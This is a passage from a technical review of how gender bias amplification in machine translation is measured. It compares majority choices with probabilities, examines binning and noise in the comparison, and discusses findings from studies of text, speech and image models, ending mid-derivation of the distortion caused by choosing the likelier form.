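When the error is calculated from majority choices, Model 1 has a binned squared error of 0.0625 and Model 2 has none. When the preferences are compared with the training ratios one profession at a time, Model 1 has no error, and Model 2 has squared gaps of 0.0025, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.0225, which average about 0.011.

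The choice of measure also matters with real data. In *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization*, Jia, Meng and colleagues (2020) measured mean amplification on the images of activities and got 0.097 using the model's top choices and 0.032 using its probabilities. The first figure is about twice the one Zhao and colleagues reported for the same image collection, so the difference between the two figures is more informative than either alone. About a third of the amplification was already present in the probabilities, and Jia and colleagues attribute the rest to the need to pick a single answer. On a second image collection, Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, reduced the measured amplification from 0.040 to 0.001 by changing only the threshold at which the model labels a person as a man.

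In their study of speech translation, Conti and colleagues compare gender preference with the training ratio term by term. They take the probabilities at the point where the gendered word appears in the model's own translation, so the word has a context, unlike the French professions. In one case, the masculine "diventato" made up 57 percent of the occurrences of the two Italian forms of "become" in the training data, yet the model's preference for the feminine "diventata" was 0.99.

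To summarise such cases, they counted how often the form the model produced was the more common of the two in training. In Spanish, one model produced 197 feminine terms, 173 of which were the rarer form in training, and 243 masculine terms, 221 of which were the more common form. These terms refer to the speaker, however, and the model can use the speaker's voice as a gender cue. A model that does so will depart from the training ratio for many women speakers, so these gaps do not measure faithfulness the way a test on professions without context does.

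## What would a perfect match look like, and what can mislead the comparison?

When the predicted ratio counts majority choices, a perfectly faithful model would not fall on the diagonal of the binned plot, even though the diagonal looks like a perfect match.

A model that has learned every ratio exactly, like Model 1 in the earlier example of four professions, chooses the masculine whenever the ratio is above 0.5. Its predicted ratio is therefore 1 for a bin entirely above 0.5 and 0 for a bin entirely below it. Plotted against the training ratio, the predicted ratio forms a step that jumps from 0 to 1 in the middle. Apart from the jump, the step meets the diagonal only where the training ratio is 0 or 1.

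Five invented bins of 20 professions each show how much this costs. To keep the sums simple, every profession has its bin's average ratio.

| Training ratio | Exact learner | Squared gap | Always masculine | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.1600 | 1 | 0.3600 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 0.0900 | 1 | 0.0900 |
| 0.85 | 1 | 0.0225 | 1 | 0.0225 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.0025 | 1 | 0.0025 |
| 1.00 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
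| Mean | | 0.055 | | 0.095 |

The exact learner has a mean squared error of 0.055, and a model that always picks the masculine has 0.095. The whole difference comes from the first bin. In the other four, the error is the same whether a model knows the ratios perfectly or not at all. At least 13 of the 15 French bins contain only professions that are mostly masculine.

To bring the error down to zero, a model would have to choose the masculine for 8 of the 20 professions in the first bin, and for 14, 17, 19 and 20 in the others. It would then prefer the rarer form for 18 of the 100 professions. There could be good reasons for some of these choices, since a count of French words is only a stand-in for what the model should have learned. But random errors would do just as well. If r is the training masculine ratio of a profession and ε is the model's error, the logarithm of the model's odds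 for the masculine form is

ln(r / (1 − r)) + ε

The model chooses the masculine whenever this is above zero. If ε follows the standard logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal distribution), the chance of a masculine choice is exactly r, and on average the bins fall on the diagonal. These errors are large, since one standard deviation multiplies or divides the odds by about six. For a profession with a ratio of 0.80, that covers preferences from 0.39 to 0.96. A model this unreliable about individual professions would still score better than the exact learner on the binned comparison. When a new training method lowers the error on that comparison, the model may have learned the ratios better, or it may only have become more erratic.

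This argument follows from the definitions, but Niu and colleagues do not discuss it. They also do not report what an exact learner would score on their 15 bins, which would be the natural comparison for their 0.037.

The nearest published result comes from a study of voter data, *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (Dong, Schein and colleagues, 2024). They examined a commercial file that estimates the probability that each US voter belongs to each racial group, then labels the voter with the most probable group. In North Carolina, 28.2 percent fewer voters were labeled African-American than had identified themselves as African-American on their registration forms. Inaccurate probabilities accounted for 16.3 points of this shortfall, and picking the most probable group accounted for the other 11.9. Dong and colleagues prove that picking the most probable group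 can distort the totals even when the probabilities are calibrated, unless every probability is 0 or 1. Drawing each label at random, in proportion to the probabilities, removed the 11.9 points but lowered accuracy from 84.4 to 77.6 percent. A translation model on the diagonal, where the gender ratios in the output match those in the training data, resembles that random draw.

*Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) likewise shows that the most accurate possible classifier can over-predict the larger class when its evidence is weak, and that any correction lowers accuracy. A gap between the step and the diagonal is therefore not evidence that the model learned poorly.

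### Averaging preferences instead of choices

Dong and colleagues advise researchers to use the probabilities themselves where possible, and this also works here. If the comparison uses gender preferences instead of choices, the exact learner falls on the diagonal with zero error, wherever the bins begin and end.

Averaging by bin still lets opposite errors cancel, so it is safer to compare each profession's preference with its own ratio before averaging anything. The five invented bins show the difference between the three ways of calculating the mean squared error:

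| Model | Majority choices, by bin | Average preference, by bin | Preference, by profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference equal to each training ratio | 0.055 | 0 | 0 |
| Preference of 1 for every profession | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| Preference of 0.78 for every profession | 0.095 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| Preference of 0 or 1, with the right number of each in every bin | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |

The third model has learned only the average ratio of the whole list, 0.78, so it gives the feminine a 22 percent share for every profession. When only majority choices are counted, it scores the same as a model that is certain of the masculine every time. The last model is certain about every profession and often wrong. It gets a perfect score from both binned measures but the worst score of all when the comparison is made by profession.

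### What one profession can change

A French bin holds 23 or 24 professions, so one profession switching from one form to the other moves the predicted ratio by about 0.04, which is enough to matter for the overall error. In a bin 0.19 from the diagonal, the typical gap for Niu and colleagues' ordinary model, one switch toward the diagonal cuts the squared gap from 0.036 to 0.022. Averaged over 15 bins, this lowers the mean squared error by about 0.001.

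Niu and colleagues report an 11 percent improvement from target factors, which is about 0.004 on a base of 0.037. Four or five switches among the 353 professions could produce it, or three if they fell in bins 0.3 from the diagonal. The actual number of switches may be much larger, since many could have cancelled out, but Niu and colleagues do not report it.

Chance would also produce some error even if a model's choices were independent random draws with exactly the right probabilities. A bin with training ratio t and n professions would then miss the diagonal by an average squared gap of t(1 − t)/n. For the five invented bins, with 24 professions each, this comes to 0.005, which is more than the reported improvement.

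Some of this noise comes from training. A model's starting parameters and the order of its training sentences are random, so two runs on the same corpus give slightly different probabilities, and the majority gender can switch for professions near 0.5. If one profession's probability changes from 0.51 to 0.49, the predicted ratio based on majority choices moves by 0.04, while the bin's average preference moves by less than 0.001.

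Wang and Russakovsky trained three kinds of image classifier five times each and found that the accuracy ranking was stable, but the ranges for bias amplification overlapped too much to rank the three. They also surveyed 48 recent machine-learning papers on fairness and found that 25 gave results without error bars. Niu and colleagues also report no repeated runs or confidence intervals for their gender comparison.

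Noise in the training counts can make a sensible model look as if it has weakened the majorities in the data. Sorting the professions by ratio pushes those with few occurrences towards the ends of the list. A profession that occurs five times, always in the masculine, has a ratio of 1.0 and goes into a top bin. If the model's preference is 0.8, the comparison records a gap of 0.2, although 0.8 may be the better estimate of how French translators treat the word. The reverse happens at the feminine end.

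### Training sentences with cues, test phrases without

The training masculine ratio is calculated from all kinds of sentences, including many that state the person's gender, but the test gives the model a bare noun. Image generation provides the clearest demonstration of how far such a mismatch can mislead. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) studied Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written descriptions, called prompts. It was trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned images.

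For each of 62 occupations, they compared the percentage of women in two sets of images: training images whose captions named the occupation, and images that the model generated from prompts like "A photo of the face of an engineer". If T is the first percentage and G the second, the amplification for an occupation is

|G − 50| − |T − 50|

and the average was 12.57 percentage points. The model seemed to exaggerate the imbalance in its data considerably.

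However, the prompts never mentioned gender, while 59.5 percent of the captions did. People seem to mention gender more often when it is unexpected. Among the training images of mechanics, the caption gave the gender for 68 percent of the women but 30 percent of the men. The images whose captions don't mention gender are more one-sided than the full set. For engineers, women made up 25 percent of all the training images, 40 percent of those whose captions mentioned gender and 10 percent of the rest. The model's own images of engineers were 10 percent female, which is amplification compared with all the training images but an exact match with those whose captions didn't mention gender.

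Seshadri and colleagues then made the texts more alike, first by selecting captions and finally by using the captions themselves as prompts:

| Training captions | Prompts | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Any that name the occupation | Standard | 12.57 |
| Without explicit gender information | Standard | 8.66 |
| Closest in wording to the prompts | Standard | 6.76 |
| Closest in wording, without explicit gender information | Standard | 4.35 |
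| Any that name the occupation | The same captions | 0.68 |
| Without explicit gender information | The same captions | 2.05 |

The figure of 0.68 is small partly because a prompt that mentions a woman nearly always produces one. The 2.05 for captions without gender information is the fairer test of the model, because the prompt doesn't determine the gender. Both figures differ from zero by more than chance would explain, so some amplification remains, but most of the original 12.57 points came from comparing unlike texts.

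The wording of a prompt also affected the results. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women. Captions with the word "president" often referred to the heads of companies and associations, but the prompt without added detail produced heads of state.

The same reasoning applies to translation. If the writers of the English sentences also mark the rarer gender more often, these cues pull the pooled ratio towards 0.5, and even a perfect learner will seem to exaggerate the imbalance. Context can also differ. In a web corpus, "driver" often means a piece of software, and the word alone doesn't indicate that the test is about a person.

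The image study's numbers do not carry over to translation, for two reasons. First, Seshadri and colleagues generated 500 images per occupation and prompt from different random starting points, so their percentages could take any value and never formed a step. A translation system that always makes the majority choice would produce a step even if the training and test sentences matched perfectly. Second, a caption without gender words still belongs to a picture of a particular man or woman, whereas a translator who meets "the engineer" without a cue may have no person to go by and may use the masculine out of convention. Leaving out the sentences with cues could therefore change a translation ratio more than it changed the image ratios, but the sentences would have to be counted to find out by how much.

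Speech translation has the opposite mismatch, because the speaker's voice is a cue that the counts don't include. In the study by Conti and colleagues, the model that used the voice better gave the correct gender for 77 to 81 percent of the feminine terms, depending on the language. Other models got 39 to 50 percent right and chose the form more common in training slightly more often, so a large gap from the training ratio was partly a sign that the model chose the correct gender.

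### Scores for phrases that the model would not write

Gender preference does not fix the other weakness of forced decoding, which is that the model might write neither form. If the masculine form has a probability of 0.003 and the feminine form 0.001, the preference for the masculine is 0.75, but the model assigns 99.6 percent of the probability to other translations.

Vamvas and Sennrich tested how misleading such forced choices can be by using them to look for faults that translation models practically never have. In one test, they replaced a random noun in a German translation with "Ding" ("thing") and checked whether the model scored the correct version higher. Their smaller models, trained to imitate the output of larger ones, gave the "Ding" version the higher score in 5.3 percent of the pairs. The models' actual translations showed no habit of writing "Ding" for no reason, so the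 scores had wrongly suggested a fault.

The false alarms came from the wording of the human translations. For a sentence about a committee voting on an appointment, one model gave its own translation a score of −0.09 per token, the human translation −3.61 and the human translation with "Ding" −2.34. Both human versions were so far from what the model would write that the order of their scores meant little. When Vamvas and Sennrich built the pairs from machine translations instead, the false alarms fell from 5.3 to 1.3 percent. For a second implausible fault, a wrong use of the genitive, they fell from 8.8 to 0.4 percent.

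None of these pairs tested gender, so the percentages do not measure the error in the French comparison. A lowercase noun without an article is also an unusual thing to translate. Web pages do contain bare job titles in menus and headings, but a model may translate these differently from job titles in sentences.

Differences in length between the forms can also mislead the comparison, and dividing the score by the number of tokens does not solve this. Eluz and colleagues found that translation software splits feminine profession nouns into more tokens than masculine ones in German, Spanish and Hebrew. Summing log-probabilities tends to favour the shorter form. According to *Under the Influence* (2026), a study of scoring methods for language models, dividing by length only replaces this bias with another that depends on how the software splits words. In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training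 Dynamics* (2025), for example, verbs split into two tokens always had a higher average score than their one-token counterparts after the early stages of training, probably because the second token is almost certain once the first is in place, which raises the average.

The plain sum is the right choice for measuring gender preference because the formula requires the actual probability of each form. The sum's bias toward short forms is mostly harmless here. Eluz and colleagues found no significant link between a gendered form's number of tokens and its accuracy after accounting for its frequency in the training data. The bias can matter for pairs like "steward" and "hôtesse de l'air", which differ in wording as well as gender.

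Comparing the probabilities of pairs like "avocat" and "avocate" (lawyer) can mislead, because some software builds the feminine by adding "e" to the token for the masculine. The probability of that token then includes both words. To tell them apart, the score must also cover whatever follows the noun, even if that is only the end of the sentence.

Sampling avoids the forced choice. Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, drew 128 random translations of each sentence from a model. For a sentence about a mechanic referred to as "she", 43 of the 128 Spanish translations were feminine, and none were when "they" replaced "she". A measure based on such samples ranked the models in much the same order as their gender accuracy did, but a simple comparison of the log-probabilities of correct and incorrect human translations did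 not.

Even if none of 128 samples contains a feminine form, the feminine share could still be about 2 percent. The sampling method that Staliūnaitė and colleagues used also discards very improbable tokens, which could remove a rare feminine form entirely.

### A protocol that repairs these faults

A comparison with the following steps would avoid most of these problems:

1. Set aside part of the parallel corpus before training. The test sentences will come from this part, so that they resemble the training sentences in subject and style.
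2. In the rest, use word alignment to find the translations of each English profession. Count only singular nouns that refer to a person.
3. Remove every sentence with a gender cue from both parts. Software can find pronouns, gendered nouns and most first names, and human annotators can check a sample with guidelines such as *ConGA*, which separate people whose gender the source reveals from those it leaves ambiguous. The training masculine ratio is now the share for sentences without a cue.
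4. Keep professions with enough remaining occurrences. With 100, the standard error of a ratio of 0.80 is 0.04. This will shorten the list considerably, and the rarer professions are better reported separately than mixed in.
5. Have the model translate about 20 test sentences for each profession. Write a second version of each translation in the other gender, changing the article, the noun and any words that agree with them. Score both versions with plain sums, calculate the gender preference and average it over the sentences. For some of the sentences, draw a few hundred unrestricted samples as a check, and note how often the model uses neither form.
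6. Subtract the training ratio from the average preference, one profession at a time. Report the mean squared gap, and also the mean gap in the direction of the majority gender, which shows whether majorities grow or shrink. For comparison, give the score of a model that has the same preference for every profession, equal to the average ratio. Bins are then needed only for drawing the plot.
7. Train each model at least five times with different random seeds. To get a confidence interval, draw professions and training runs at random with replacement, recalculate the difference between the two models, and repeat this a thousand times. The middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. If it includes zero, the experiment has not shown that one model is more faithful than the other.

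The last step requires ten training runs to compare two models. Niu and colleagues trained 72 models for the other half of their study, on capital letters, and limited the computation by using 5 million sentence pairs for each. A gender comparison could do the same, but fewer professions would have 100 usable occurrences in a corpus a tenth the size of their 50 million pairs.

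## Does the output copy the training ratio or exaggerate it?

The most direct comparison found mild exaggeration. Ondoño-Soler and Forcada had a system translate its own training sentences again, which avoided the mismatch between training sentences and test phrases. In the output, nearly every profession shifted towards its majority gender, most of them apparently by no more than five percentage points. Other researchers disagree about how much the training ratio matters, partly because their test material reveals each person's gender.

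### Translating the training sentences again

The system was a public English–Spanish model trained on about 154 million sentence pairs. For each of 88 noun pairs, Ondoño-Soler and Forcada took 300 to 1,000 training sentences, had the system translate the English side, and counted the masculine and feminine forms of the Spanish noun in its output. The training and output ratios thus come from the same English sentences, with the same gender cues. This test favors the system because it has already seen the human translations, and Ondoño-Soler and Forcada expect the distortion to be larger on new text.

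Seshadri and colleagues found very little amplification in their equivalent test, with training captions as prompts. In translation, the majority gender's share grew for all but three of the 88 pairs. These are some of the rows:

| English noun | Spanish forms | Corpus: feminine / masculine | Output: feminine / masculine | Feminine share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | enfermera / enfermero | 626 / 360 | 669 / 310 | 63% → 68% |
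| Dancer | bailarina / bailarín | 371 / 617 | 301 / 670 | 38% → 31% |
| Choreographer | coreógrafa / coreógrafo | 270 / 726 | 212 / 781 | 27% → 21% |
| Teacher | maestra / maestro | 110 / 871 | 45 / 776 | 11% → 5% |
| Bartender | camarera / camarero | 114 / 868 | 20 / 670 | 12% → 3% |
| Hairdresser | peluquera / peluquero | 285 / 692 | 262 / 595 | 29% → 31% |
| Dancer (flamenco) | bailaora / bailaor | 392 / 276 | 36 / 9 | 59% → 80% |
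| Counselor | orientadora / orientador | 84 / 339 | 0 / 4 | 20% → 0% |

If each pair were equally likely to move either way, there would be almost no chance of 85 out of 88 moving towards the majority. The true number may be slightly lower, because Ondoño-Soler and Forcada also describe the three exceptions as the only reversals of at least one point, which could leave out smaller ones. The shifts are small compared with those of a system that always chose the majority, which would have produced none of this system's 212 feminine choreographers.

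The largest shifts in the table are the least reliable. The 20-point fall for "counselor" is based on four translations, because the system used other Spanish wording in nearly all of the 423 sentences. The shift for "trainer" as "capacitador" is also based on four translations, the one for "curator" as "conservador" on 16, and the 21-point rise for flamenco dancers on 45. Among the published rows with at least a hundred output forms, the biggest change is about nine points, for "bartender".

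A milder version of this problem affects "teacher". The masculine and feminine counts both fell, and 160 fewer sentences contained either form. The system may have translated some of the women as "profesora", which would lower the share of "maestra" without changing anyone's gender. The rows for choreographers and dancers are better evidence because their masculine counts rose. Switching to synonyms cannot cause that, so dozens of sentences must have changed from feminine to masculine.

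The correct sampling errors are about twice those that Ondoño-Soler and Forcada report, and with them none of the three exceptions can be distinguished from chance. The share of "peluquera" rose by 1.4 points, less than one standard deviation for a sample of that size. "Comisaria", a third translation of "curator", rose by 2 points on 215 translations, and "alumna" (student) rose by 2 points because of four feminine forms.

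The correction weakens the main result less. The formula is for a single random sample, but here both counts come from the same sentences, so only sentences that switch gender add noise to the change. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 choreographer sentences became masculine and 40 became feminine. The standard error of the change would be √140 / 1,000, or about 1.2 points, well below the observed fall of six points.

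The system's output also favored the more common of two synonyms more strongly than the corpus did. In 1,000 sentences where the corpus translates "teacher" as either "maestro" or "profesor", in any gender, forms of "maestro" rose from 598 in the corpus to 623 in the output, and forms of "profesor" fell from 402 to 366. Ondoño-Soler and Forcada therefore treat the gender shift as one case of a general loss of variety in machine translation.

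### Asking translators whether the gender could be reversed

Ondoño-Soler and Forcada suspected that the system falls back on the more common gender when a sentence gives no cue to gender. To find out how often cues are missing, they took ten training sentences for each of five nouns (nurse, engineer, scientist, researcher and lawyer) and reversed the gender of the Spanish noun and of any words that agree with it. They excluded one sentence because it contained an agreement error, which left 49. Sixteen people who translate from English into Spanish, most of them translation graduates or professionals, then judged whether the noun's translation would be correct in at least one context they could think of. They did not know about the reversal.

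At least half of the translators accepted 39 of the 49 sentences, or 80 percent. At least three quarters accepted 23 sentences, and all sixteen accepted only six, or 12 percent. Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.26 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The survey therefore supports the claim that many training sentences give no usable cue, but the share could be anywhere from 12 to 80 percent, depending on how many translators have to agree.

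Some refusals may have had nothing to do with cues. In one test sentence, "scientists" who expect the sea level to rise became "las científicas". The English doesn't indicate gender, but a feminine plural in Spanish normally means that everyone in the group is a woman, and a translator could find that unlikely. Four of the five nouns are mostly masculine in the corpus, so most reversals were probably from masculine to feminine, which would have made ambiguity look rarer than it is.

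Ondoño-Soler and Forcada also did not link the survey to the first experiment by checking whether the system changed the gender more often in sentences that the translators considered ambiguous. Their explanation is plausible, but that comparison would have tested it.

### Rare forms and split words

A low training ratio can also cause errors in sentences that do state the gender. Eluz and colleagues studied this with WinoMT and two translation models, OpusMT and mBART50, which translated into German, Spanish and Hebrew. They counted each gendered form in OPUS-100, a sample of OpusMT's training collection.

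For each form they calculated an F1 score, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, which is high only when both are high. For "Ärztin" (female physician), recall is the share of sentences about a female physician that the model translates with a correct feminine form, and precision is the share of the model's uses of "Ärztin" that are correct.

Feminine forms tend to have more tokens, so Eluz and colleagues expected models to prefer masculine ones. The correlations partly supported this. When they compared stereotypical with anti-stereotypical forms, a larger difference in tokens went with a larger difference in F1 (correlations of −0.37 in German, −0.37 in Spanish and −0.41 in Hebrew). The correlations are negative because the stereotypical form usually has fewer tokens and a higher score. When they compared masculine with feminine forms, the correlations were weaker, from −0.11 to −0.25,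 and none was statistically significant.

However, tokenisers split rare words more often, so the number of tokens may only be a sign of rarity. Eluz and colleagues tested this as a question of conditional independence:

F1 ⊥ number of tokens | frequency

Once a form's frequency is known, its number of tokens does not help predict its accuracy. Suppose that two forms each occur 50 times in the corpus, one as a single token and the other split into three. If splitting reduced accuracy, the three-token form should have the lower F1. The researchers used the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, a test for a steady rise or fall across ordered groups, and found no significant effect of splitting (p = 0.78 for German, 0.62 for Spanish and 0.39 for Hebrew), but frequency correlated significantly with accuracy.

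A high p-value doesn't prove independence, because with only 45 to 67 pairs of forms per language, a modest effect of splitting could go undetected. The adjustment for frequency is also less exact because the frequencies come from a sample of the training collection.

### Balanced sentences and a larger stereotype gap

Eluz and colleagues then intervened in the training. They continued training OpusMT on short sentences of the form "He is the [profession]" and "She is the [profession]", in equal numbers. They adjusted only the embedding layer, which holds the numerical representation of each token, and the training took about ten minutes. The table gives the results before and after:

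| Measure | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct gender (%) | 62.2 → 67.1 | 56.3 → 58.9 | 52.1 → 54.0 |
| Masculine–feminine gap | 9.6 → −2.9 | 16.4 → 10.9 | 12.3 → 7.8 |
| Stereotype gap | 12.5 → 21.5 | 16.7 → 20.0 | 40.4 → 35.1 |
| BLEU | 31.4 → 31.3 | 42.8 → 42.0 | 36.0 → 35.8 |

The masculine–feminine gap is the F1 score for sentences about men minus the score for sentences about women. The stereotype gap compares sentences that match gender stereotypes, such as those about male doctors and female nurses, with sentences that go against them. BLEU, which measures how closely translations resemble human ones, barely changed.

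Eluz and colleagues also tried adding every profession form to the vocabulary so that the software would never split one. Compared with balanced training alone, accuracy rose by 0.7 points in German but fell by 0.9 in Spanish and 1.6 in Hebrew, and BLEU fell in all three languages. These results fit their conclusion that the frequency of the forms matters more than how the software splits them.

In German and Spanish the stereotype gap grew while the masculine–feminine gap shrank. Saunders and Byrne (2020), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, explain how a low stereotype gap can be misleading. A model that makes nearly everyone masculine gets about half of each group right, so its stereotype gap is close to zero. The gap can grow when the model starts to use feminine forms, as in this invented example with 100 sentences of each type:

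| Sentences about | Correct, always masculine | Correct, some feminine forms |
|---|---|---|
| Male doctors | 100 | 100 |
| Female doctors | 0 | 10 |
| Male nurses | 100 | 80 |
| Female nurses | 0 | 60 |
| Masculine–feminine gap (points) | 100 | 55 |
| Stereotype gap (points) | 0 | 35 |

Overall accuracy rises from 50 to 62.5 percent and accuracy for women improves greatly, but most of the new feminine forms refer to nurses, including some male nurses.

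Eluz and colleagues do not report results for the four types of sentence separately, so it is unclear whether this happened in their models. Manna and colleagues do for English–Italian, and their results show the same pattern when Llama 2 is compared with TowerInstruct, a version of it trained further for translation. The accuracy gap between men and women is 58 points in Llama 2 and 21 in TowerInstruct, but the stereotype gap is slightly larger in TowerInstruct, at 26 points instead of 25. Accuracy for women rose from 40 to 65 percent in stereotypically female jobs and from 10 to 41 percent in stereotypically male ones. It fell most for men in stereotypically female jobs, from 70 to 58 percent.

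The balanced training shows that a small amount of new data can change a model's choice of gender, but it doesn't show that the ratio alone is responsible. Every new sentence begins with "He" or "She", so it also teaches the model to follow a pronoun. Training on the same sentences in unequal numbers would separate the two effects. The new sentences also use the professions in WinoMT, so the model may just have learned the feminine forms needed for the test. Saunders and Byrne guarded against this in their own experiments with a second training set that contained none of the test's professions.

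### When the speaker's voice supplies the gender

Conti and colleagues challenge the assumption that gender bias in speech translation simply reflects the training data. They cite the work on split words as one of the studies that make this assumption. They tested models on recordings from MuST-SHE, a benchmark in which speakers describe themselves in words that have no gender in English, such as "I have become a student". Their main model, which they call the Transformer, translated 440 of these terms into Spanish, 355 into French and 357 into Italian. When it wrote a feminine form, that form was rarer in the training data than the masculine one 88 percent of the time in Spanish, 86 percent in French and 92 percent in Italian.

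These percentages mostly reflect how common masculine forms are. For 394 of the 440 Spanish terms, the masculine form was the more frequent one in the training data. If the feminine outputs were spread over the terms at random, about 90 percent of them would be the rarer form of the term, and the observed figure is 88 percent. The same calculation gives 89 percent for French and 93 percent for Italian.

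A more informative comparison is between terms whose feminine form was more common in training and all other terms. By Conti and colleagues' counts, the model used the feminine only slightly more often for the first group. Across the three languages, it used the feminine for 58 of those 109 terms (53 percent) and for 443 of the other 1,043 (42 percent).

The ratio has little influence here because the Transformer can use the speaker's voice as a gender cue. It got most of the feminine terms and 91 to 94 percent of the masculine ones right. Its frequent use of rare forms therefore doesn't rule out an effect of training ratios on ambiguous text, which has no voice cue. Conti and colleagues also warn against treating this kind of accuracy as a goal in itself, since a voice does not always match a speaker's gender.

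Masking the features of each recording that most affected the choice of gender confirmed the role of the voice. Masking up to 20 percent of these features reversed 52 to 67 percent of the feminine outputs, depending on the language, but only 19 to 25 percent of the masculine ones. In the reversed cases, the most influential word was often "I". The masculine forms seem to depend less on the audio, much as the masculine articles in text translation depend less on the pronoun.

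Speech translation models that capture little information about gender from the speaker's voice tend to use masculine forms. *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (2025) compares how much of this information can be recovered from inside several models. The models that contained more of it translated the speaker's gender more accurately. Seamless contained almost none and produced mostly masculine forms, and its score for feminine terms never exceeded 17.6.

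### The decoder without the audio

To see what their models had learned apart from the voice, Conti and colleagues replaced the encoder's output with zeros. The decoder, the part of the model that writes the translation, could then use only the words already written. The researchers calculated the decoder's gender preference for each term and repeated the test on a second group of models, the Conformers, which use the voice less well.

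The table compares these preferences with the training data. The last two columns, derived from Conti and colleagues' counts, show how often the masculine was the more common form in training and how often the decoder gave it the higher probability.

| Model and language | Average training masculine ratio | Decoder's average masculine preference | Masculine more common in training | Masculine more probable for decoder |
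|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, Spanish | 0.68 | 0.76 | 90% | 84% |
| Transformer, French | 0.71 | 0.81 | 89% | 88% |
| Transformer, Italian | 0.68 | 0.73 | 93% | 84% |
| Conformer, Spanish | 0.68 | 0.64 | 88% | 65% |
| Conformer, French | 0.72 | 0.63 | 91% | 66% |
| Conformer, Italian | 0.68 | 0.64 | 92% | 68% |

Measured by average preference, the Transformer's decoder exaggerates the masculine share by 5 to 10 points, while the Conformers' decoders understate it by 4 to 9. (Conti and colleagues give 0.74 as the bottom of the Transformer's range in their summary, but 0.73 for Italian in their detailed results.) Both kinds of model learned from the same corpus, so lopsided data does not automatically lead to exaggeration.

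By majority choice, the Transformer's decoder favours the masculine for 84 to 88 percent of the terms, slightly fewer than the 89 to 93 percent expected of a model that had learned every term's ratio exactly. Its share is 16 or 17 points above the average training ratio, about twice the gap found with the preferences. This larger gap is not evidence of exaggeration, since a model with the exact ratios would exceed the average by even more. The decoder's average preference is high because it favours the masculine more strongly for those terms than the training ratios warrant.

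The test is an imperfect measure of how the models treat ambiguous text. A decoder never receives an input of zeros in training, so its response may be unusual. The words already generated can also be marked for gender, as an earlier adjective might be. The Transformer's decoder had an average masculine preference of 0.85 to 0.88 for terms that the complete model made masculine, and 0.58 to 0.71 for terms it made feminine. Because the audio was removed, this difference must come from the earlier words or from the terms themselves.

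In the complete models, the voice often overrides the decoder's preference. In 70 to 78 percent of the cases where the Transformer produced a feminine form, its decoder alone favoured the masculine. As a result, only 55 to 57 percent of the Transformer's outputs were masculine, well below the training ratio, even though its decoder had a stronger masculine skew than the data. The preferences of the decoder and the complete model were more closely correlated in the Conformers (0.62 to 0.65) than in the Transformer (0.38 to 0.47).

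### One system, several results

Most of these findings are compatible, because the same system can give very different results depending on the cues in the test. Suppose that an invented corpus contains 1,000 sentences about engineers:

| English source | Masculine translations | Feminine translations |
|---|---|---|
| With a gender cue | 500 | 150 |
| Without a cue | 300 | 50 |
| Total | 800 | 200 |

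A system trained on this corpus follows every masculine cue and nine out of ten feminine cues, and it uses the masculine whenever there is no cue. Each type of test would then give a different answer:

- If the system retranslates the training sentences, it writes 135 feminine forms instead of 200. The masculine share rises from 80 to 86.5 percent, a mild exaggeration like the one in Spanish.
- If every sentence has a pronoun, as in WinoMT, it gets all the men right and 90 percent of the women. The rarer form has more errors, as in the experiments on split words.
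- If half the speakers in a set of recordings are women and their voices work as well as pronouns, 45 percent of the output is feminine. Every one of these forms is the rarer one in training, but the system is following the speakers.
- If no sentence has a cue, the output is entirely masculine. The right comparison is with the 350 training sentences without a cue, which are 86 percent masculine, so the system exaggerates by 14 points.

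The retranslation test therefore understates the exaggeration in ambiguous sentences, because it also includes sentences with cues. Ondoño-Soler and Forcada did not separate the two kinds of sentence, so the size of the effect on ambiguous Spanish text is unknown. The evidence for exaggeration in text translation also comes from only one system and one language pair. Unlike the invented system, the Conformers' decoders had preferences below the training ratio.

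For large language models, researchers have measured how often translations default to masculine forms, but not the gender ratio in the training data. Manna and colleagues also tested TowerBase, which is Llama 2 with further training on monolingual and parallel text. On the WinoMT sentences without a gender cue, 85.6 percent of its forms were masculine. Additional training on translation instructions, which turns TowerBase into TowerInstruct, lowered that share by ten points. Without gender counts from the training text, researchers can't tell whether either model exaggerates the training ratio.

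## Why does the majority gender gain ground in translation?

The majority gender's share can grow in translation for two reasons. The model may give the majority form too much probability, or its probabilities may be right and decoding may cause the shift, because beam search outputs a form with 80 percent probability every time. The Spanish retranslation test measured the two effects together.

### Always choosing the likelier form

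Suppose 100 training sentences contain the word "doctor". Ten have a feminine cue, 20 a masculine cue and 70 no cue. The translators followed every cue and used the feminine in 10 of the 70 sentences without one. A perfect model would follow the cues and give the feminine a probability of 10/70, or about 0.14, when there is no cue.

| Sentences | Number | Feminine in training | Feminine if the system takes the likelier form | Feminine if it samples (average) |
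|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine cue | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Masculine cue | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No cue | 70 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 10 | 20 |

Choosing the more likely form each time halves the feminine share, from 20 to 10 percent, even though the model has learned everything correctly. Sampling keeps the share at 20 percent on average. A single run would usually give between 14 and 26 percent, because the number of feminine forms in the 70 sentences has a standard deviation of about 2.9.

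For the general rule, let r be the masculine share among the training translations of sentences without a cue. If r is above 0.5, the output is always masculine and the share rises by 1 − r. If r is below 0.5, the output is always feminine and the masculine share falls by r. In both cases

distortion = min(r, 1 − r)

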